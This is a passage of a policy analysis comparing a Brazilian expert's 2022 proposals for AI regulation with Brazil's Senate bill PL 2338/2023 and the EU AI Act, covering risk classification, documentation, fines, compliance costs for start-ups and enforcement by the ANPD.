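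They were also firmer on trade secrets, which they thought should not excuse a lack of transparency or accountability. They did not choose between full and limited disclosure, but leaving the cause of a wrongful refusal out of a record to protect a trade secret would be hard to reconcile with their position.

The institutes rejected fault-based liability in all circumstances. The hairdresser would then not have to prove that the lender had been careless, and the lender could not escape liability by showing that it had been careful. A legislator could still combine this with Pacheco da Silva's idea by letting proof of care reduce a fine or compensation, but this would need explicit wording.

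Some of their other proposals partly address the objections from the hearing. They wanted impact assessments before, during and after a system's use, which partly meets Avelino's position, although a company can assess its own system and then launch it without anyone's approval. They wanted transparency to suit the people receiving the information and their ability to use it, which is closer to da Hora's concern than a technical record is. They also wanted every company to be able to carry out human review, and an employee who looked at the hairdresser's file would probably notice the missing income within a minute.

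The institutes also gave the example of face recognition by the police and in criminal justice, which they considered at least high-risk because it had repeatedly led to wrongful arrests and convictions, especially of Black people.

They were less certain than Pacheco da Silva about the authority, and wanted the commission to consider whether Brazil needed a new body. They suggested turning the ANPD into a regulatory agency with a special directorate for AI. Whatever body took on the work would need independence, a guaranteed income and participation from different sectors. Part of this has since happened. A provisional measure in 2025 and then a law in 2026 changed the ANPD's name in the LGPD from "authority" to "agency".

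## His proposals beside the Brazilian bill and the EU AI Act

The bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 includes much of what Pacheco da Silva had asked for, and is stricter than his proposals on some points. It bans certain uses of AI, requires companies to document and test high-risk systems, and makes the ANPD the coordinator of a national system of supervision. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record, names only four senators who voted against it. The Senate archived PL 21/2020 on the same day. The European Union's AI Act, adopted earlier that year, has a similar structure. Pacheco da Silva did not discuss the EU Act in his testimony and has made no known public comment on the Senate's text, so he might see the parallels differently.

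Nobody can yet judge either text by its results. The Brazilian bill is still in the Chamber, and the Senate's text remains the best guide to what Brazil might require. The EU amended its Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

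| | Pacheco da Silva (2022) | PL 2338/2023, Senate text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | An authority defines them; one level is unacceptable | Bans (Art. 13) and an open list of high-risk uses (Art. 14) | Bans (Art. 5) and lists of high-risk uses (Art. 6, Annexes I and III) |
| Documentation | Compulsory internal records | Compulsory for high-risk systems (Art. 18) | Compulsory for high-risk systems (Arts. 11 and 12) |
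| Impact assessment | Not proposed separately | For high-risk systems (Art. 25) | For some users of high-risk systems (Art. 27) |
| Confidentiality | Limited disclosure to the authority | Protection for trade secrets | Inspectors have access but must keep secrets (Arts. 74 and 78) |
| Supervision | An authority, preferably public | The ANPD with sector regulators (Arts. 46 and 47) | National authorities and the EU's AI Office (Arts. 64 and 70) |
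| Highest fine for breaking high-risk duties | Not specified | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million (Art. 50) | €15 million or 3% of world revenue (Art. 99) |
| Small firms | Not specified | Possibly a simpler preliminary assessment | Simpler documentation and a lower limit on fines (Arts. 11 and 99) |

### Risk levels

The senators themselves decided much of what Pacheco da Silva had wanted to leave to an authority. Their high-risk list includes software that sorts job applications, so a start-up selling it would know on the day the law passed that its product was high-risk.

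The senators were less demanding about systems that are not on the list. The commission of jurists had wanted every supplier to assess the risk of its system before putting it on the market. In *Complementação de Voto*, a report from early December 2024, the Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, explains that this preliminary assessment was now a good practice rather than a requirement, out of respect for economic freedom. A company with an unusual product may therefore never ask whether it is dangerous. In the EU, a company whose product falls within a listed area can claim that it poses no significant risk, but it must record its reasons before selling it.

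Gomes also removed the systems that internet platforms use from the high-risk list. He considered the earlier wording too generic and said that the law must never serve to restrict freedom of expression.

### Records, tests and trade secrets

Article 18 of the bill requires companies that develop or use high-risk systems to document them, test them and take measures against discriminatory bias. The EU Act is more detailed. It requires developers to describe the design, the training data and the tests, look for biases in the data that could lead to discrimination, and keep the documents for ten years after the product goes on sale. IP.rec and CEPI had suggested keeping documents for at least two years.

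The Brazilian bill and the EU AI Act both require testing, so a start-up that had run no tests would be breaking the law. Under a duty only to keep records, it could comply because it would have no tests to record. But their duties are narrower than the ones Pacheco da Silva described. They apply only to high-risk systems, so the maker of a football video game would have little to document.

He had also left open which records developers and customers should each keep. Gomes partly answered this for general-purpose and generative systems that pose a systemic risk. Their developers would have to provide technical documentation and instructions clear enough for other companies to understand how the system works. This could help a lender that rents a large model and builds its scoring software on top of it. Gomes also refused to exempt companies that change only the purpose of a system, since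 a new purpose can change the risk.

The bill requires an algorithmic impact assessment for every high-risk system. The EU requires its equivalent mainly from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software in Lisbon would not have to do one, but in São Paulo either the employer or the developer would. Gomes lightened the Brazilian duty by removing what he called excessive requirements. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, after requests from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) he also dropped a provision that would have let workers help write reports on fundamental rights.

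The EU's approach to trade secrets is close to a compromise between the two arrangements Pacheco da Silva described. The developer keeps the documentation and hands it over when an authority gives a reason for wanting it. Inspectors can also examine the training data and, as a last resort, the source code. They must by law keep what they learn confidential. Most designs would therefore never enter a central archive, but once an inspector has asked for one, the company depends on the kind of confidentiality promise that Pacheco da Silva did not trust.

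Under the Brazilian bill, a company can cite trade secrets when someone asks it to explain a decision. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment to make all the rights of people affected by high-risk systems subject to trade secrets, technical feasibility and usefulness, among other criteria. A company could have used the usefulness criterion in particular to refuse almost any request. Gomes rejected the amendment because he thought the bill already struck a balance.

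### Fines

Pacheco da Silva wanted companies to have an incentive to test for bias, but he did not propose any fines. The bill's limits on fines are nearly the same as those in the LGPD. A start-up with R$10 million in revenue could be fined up to R$200,000 for an infringement, so a few weeks of testing would look cheap if it thought someone would check. For a company that earns R$10 billion in Brazil, the R$50 million ceiling is only 0.5% of revenue, so it would probably worry more about the regulators' power to suspend its system.

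The EU caps fines for a large company at €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a small company, the lower of the two applies. When setting a fine, European authorities must also consider the precautions the company took, which is close to Pacheco da Silva's idea of rewarding proof of care.

### What the law could cost a start-up

FIEMG (2025), the federation of industries of Minas Gerais, accepts that the lack of a specific AI law causes legal uncertainty, and asks for clear rules that protect rights without holding back innovation. CIPL (2024), an information policy think tank, supported the risk-based approach in its comments on the bill as filed, but objected to fixed categories. It wanted companies to be able to show that a listed system was less dangerous than the list implied.

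An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) is more hostile, warning that a law meant to make business more predictable could do the opposite if the Chamber leaves the text as it is. The warning has some merit, because regulators would still have to write many of the details, and start-ups cannot budget for those rules until they do.

The better-known cost estimates come from Europe. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these amounts are 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission's consultants had estimated how long each task would take and what the labour would cost. The Commission was defending its own proposal, and neither it nor the Center for Data Innovation was studying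 Brazil.

Even costs as low as the Commission's figures could be a serious problem for a small company. If a start-up's product brings in only €30,000, they would take 30% to 48% of that. A simple product might need less paperwork than the average one, but the start-up would still have to find out what the law required.

This is a problem for Pacheco da Silva's argument that start-ups need a legal duty to test, because a legal duty does not give a start-up the money for testing. A start-up that cannot afford it may raise its prices, leave the market or fill in the forms as cheaply as possible. His argument explains why small companies need a rule, but it is also a reason for legislators to make that rule cheap to follow.

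Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister, proposed a lighter replacement text in 2023. The Senate did not adopt it, but Gomes partly accepted several of Pontes's other amendments, including some that reduced the requirements for impact assessments and some that changed the exceptions to the law. In September 2024 the Senate committee held a hearing on self-regulation and good practices, where speakers included the CNI and an American technology industry association. Data Privacy Brasil saw the changes that followed in November as a move towards private interests, and said publicly that it was worried senators were diluting the bill. Some complaints about the bill's burden may be out of date, because industry has already won a voluntary preliminary assessment and a shorter high-risk list.

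The bill's defenders argue that it leaves room for new companies. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, wants to make the preliminary assessment compulsory again. It points out that the law would not apply to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and concludes that the assessment would not affect innovation at all. That conclusion goes too far, because start-ups often launch early to get customers to pay for further development, and a cost at launch can still determine whether they survive. The coalition is more persuasive when it says that regulators could give small and medium-sized companies a simpler assessment, though it would still hold them to the same duties as other companies if they sold a high-risk product.

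CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, welcomes the bill's support for business. The bill encourages the government to buy Brazilian AI systems and lets companies of different sizes test new technology in supervised environments. A government contract could pay for a great deal of compliance, but this would do little for a start-up that sells only to private employers.

Pacheco da Silva's idea of standard records may be more useful to that start-up. If the authority published a short form listing the tests expected of hiring software, the start-up would not need to pay a lawyer to work out what "adequate documentation" meant. Similarly, the EU lets small companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Such a form reduces the cost of paperwork, but the company still has to pay for the tests.

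### Who would enforce it

Under the SIA, the system the Senate designed, existing regulators would do most of the supervision in their own sectors. The Central Bank would supervise banks, for instance, and the telecommunications agency Anatel would supervise phone companies. The ANPD would coordinate these regulators and have full powers to write rules, inspect companies and punish them in any economic activity without its own regulator. Brasil de Fato describes this gap-filling role as residual.

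The ANPD's residual powers could cover many systems. Recruitment has no regulator comparable to the Central Bank, so the ANPD might well end up overseeing the software that sorts job applications. Some senators wanted to delete the residual powers because they thought these would concentrate too much power in one body. Gomes kept them and clarified that they only fill a gap and do not overlap with other regulators' powers. Without them, the start-up in the example might have no regulator.

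The ANPD had argued for a hybrid system of this kind, with a central coordinator, in May 2024. It presented itself as the most suitable body for the job because of its mandate to protect personal data (ANPD, 2024). An agency's view of its own suitability deserves some caution, but CGI.br, which would not gain the same powers, also supports the choice. The arrangement fits Pacheco da Silva's plan fairly well, since the ANPD could define the core of the records for everyone and sector regulators could add what they needed.

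A separate government bill, reproduced by IAB Nacional (2026), an institute of Brazilian lawyers, gives more detail on the SIA's structure. Only the president can propose laws that create federal executive bodies or change their duties, which helps explain why the government sent Congress its own bill. Besides the sector regulators, the SIA would include a council called CBIA to set policies and guidelines for AI, including for economic and technological development. Another council, CRIA, would help regulators cooperate, and CECIA, a committee of experts independent of the regulated sectors, would provide advice.

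The government would decide by decree who sits on CRIA and CECIA, and which regulators belong to the SIA. It could therefore add a regulator quickly when a new problem appeared, but it could also leave one out, and a company's supervisor might change after an election. Frequent changes would make it harder to maintain the common parameters that Pacheco da Silva wanted.

### Who may reclassify a system

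Senators also disagreed about how far regulators should be able to extend the high-risk list. Gomes insisted on an open list, with the listed uses serving as examples. He argued that a closed list would leave the law static and give an unfair advantage to companies whose equally risky products were not on it. But he accepted that regulators should have less discretion, and added a requirement in Article 16 that they justify and account for their additions.

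Senator Marcos Rogério wanted to stop regulators from considering risks to the integrity of information, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism when they add to the list. Gomes kept those criteria. But on 5 December 2024, the committee accepted another of Rogério's amendments, which Gomes had rejected shortly before. It leaves any regulation of online content that could affect freedom of expression, including regulation of AI that moderates or recommends posts, to specific legislation. This makes it harder for regulators to add the platform systems that the senators had removed back to the open list.

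The EU gives its regulators less freedom. The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only in areas the Act already covers, and only if they are at least as risky as those on the list. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can block an addition. National authorities can also overrule a company that has wrongly exempted its own product. Pacheco da Silva would have given the authority more freedom than either text does. Under the Brazilian bill, a regulator must at least give reasons before reclassifying a start-up's unlisted product, though the start-up may still have to rebuild it after selling it.

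### Whether the ANPD could carry out his plan

The ANPD has grown since Pacheco da Silva spoke. *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026*, the law that confirmed its status as an agency, lists 218 posts. Under *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026*, the agency began to exercise its powers in full. It has also gained some practical experience with AI through a pilot test environment for AI systems, described in its annual report for 2025.

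ANPD's workload also grew in 2025, when the government made it responsible for protecting children and adolescents online. ANPD says it added three topics to its regulatory agenda because of this work, and that it reorganised itself in April 2026. It also has to fill vacant posts with people who understand machine learning, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

If the agency could spare 40 people for AI audits, and each audit took two of them a month, it could complete about 240 audits a year. That might be enough to investigate serious complaints and check a sample of high-risk products, especially if the Central Bank and other regulators oversaw their own sectors. It would not be enough to inspect every high-risk system before launch, which Rodolfo Avelino had wanted for sensitive systems.

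Standard records would help a small agency more than a large one. An auditor who knows where to find the test results can review more cases and quickly see when a company has left something out. The agency could write the common part of the form with a few specialists, long before it had enough staff for regular audits. But if nobody read the forms, companies would soon notice, and a start-up with little money would have even less reason to do the tests properly.

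The EU's experience suggests that preparation takes longer than legislators expect. The European Commission proposed the postponement partly because technical standards were late and some countries were slow to choose their authorities. Brazil has already chosen the ANPD as its coordinator, but the agency would still have to agree on common risk criteria with regulators that have their own laws, staff and priorities.
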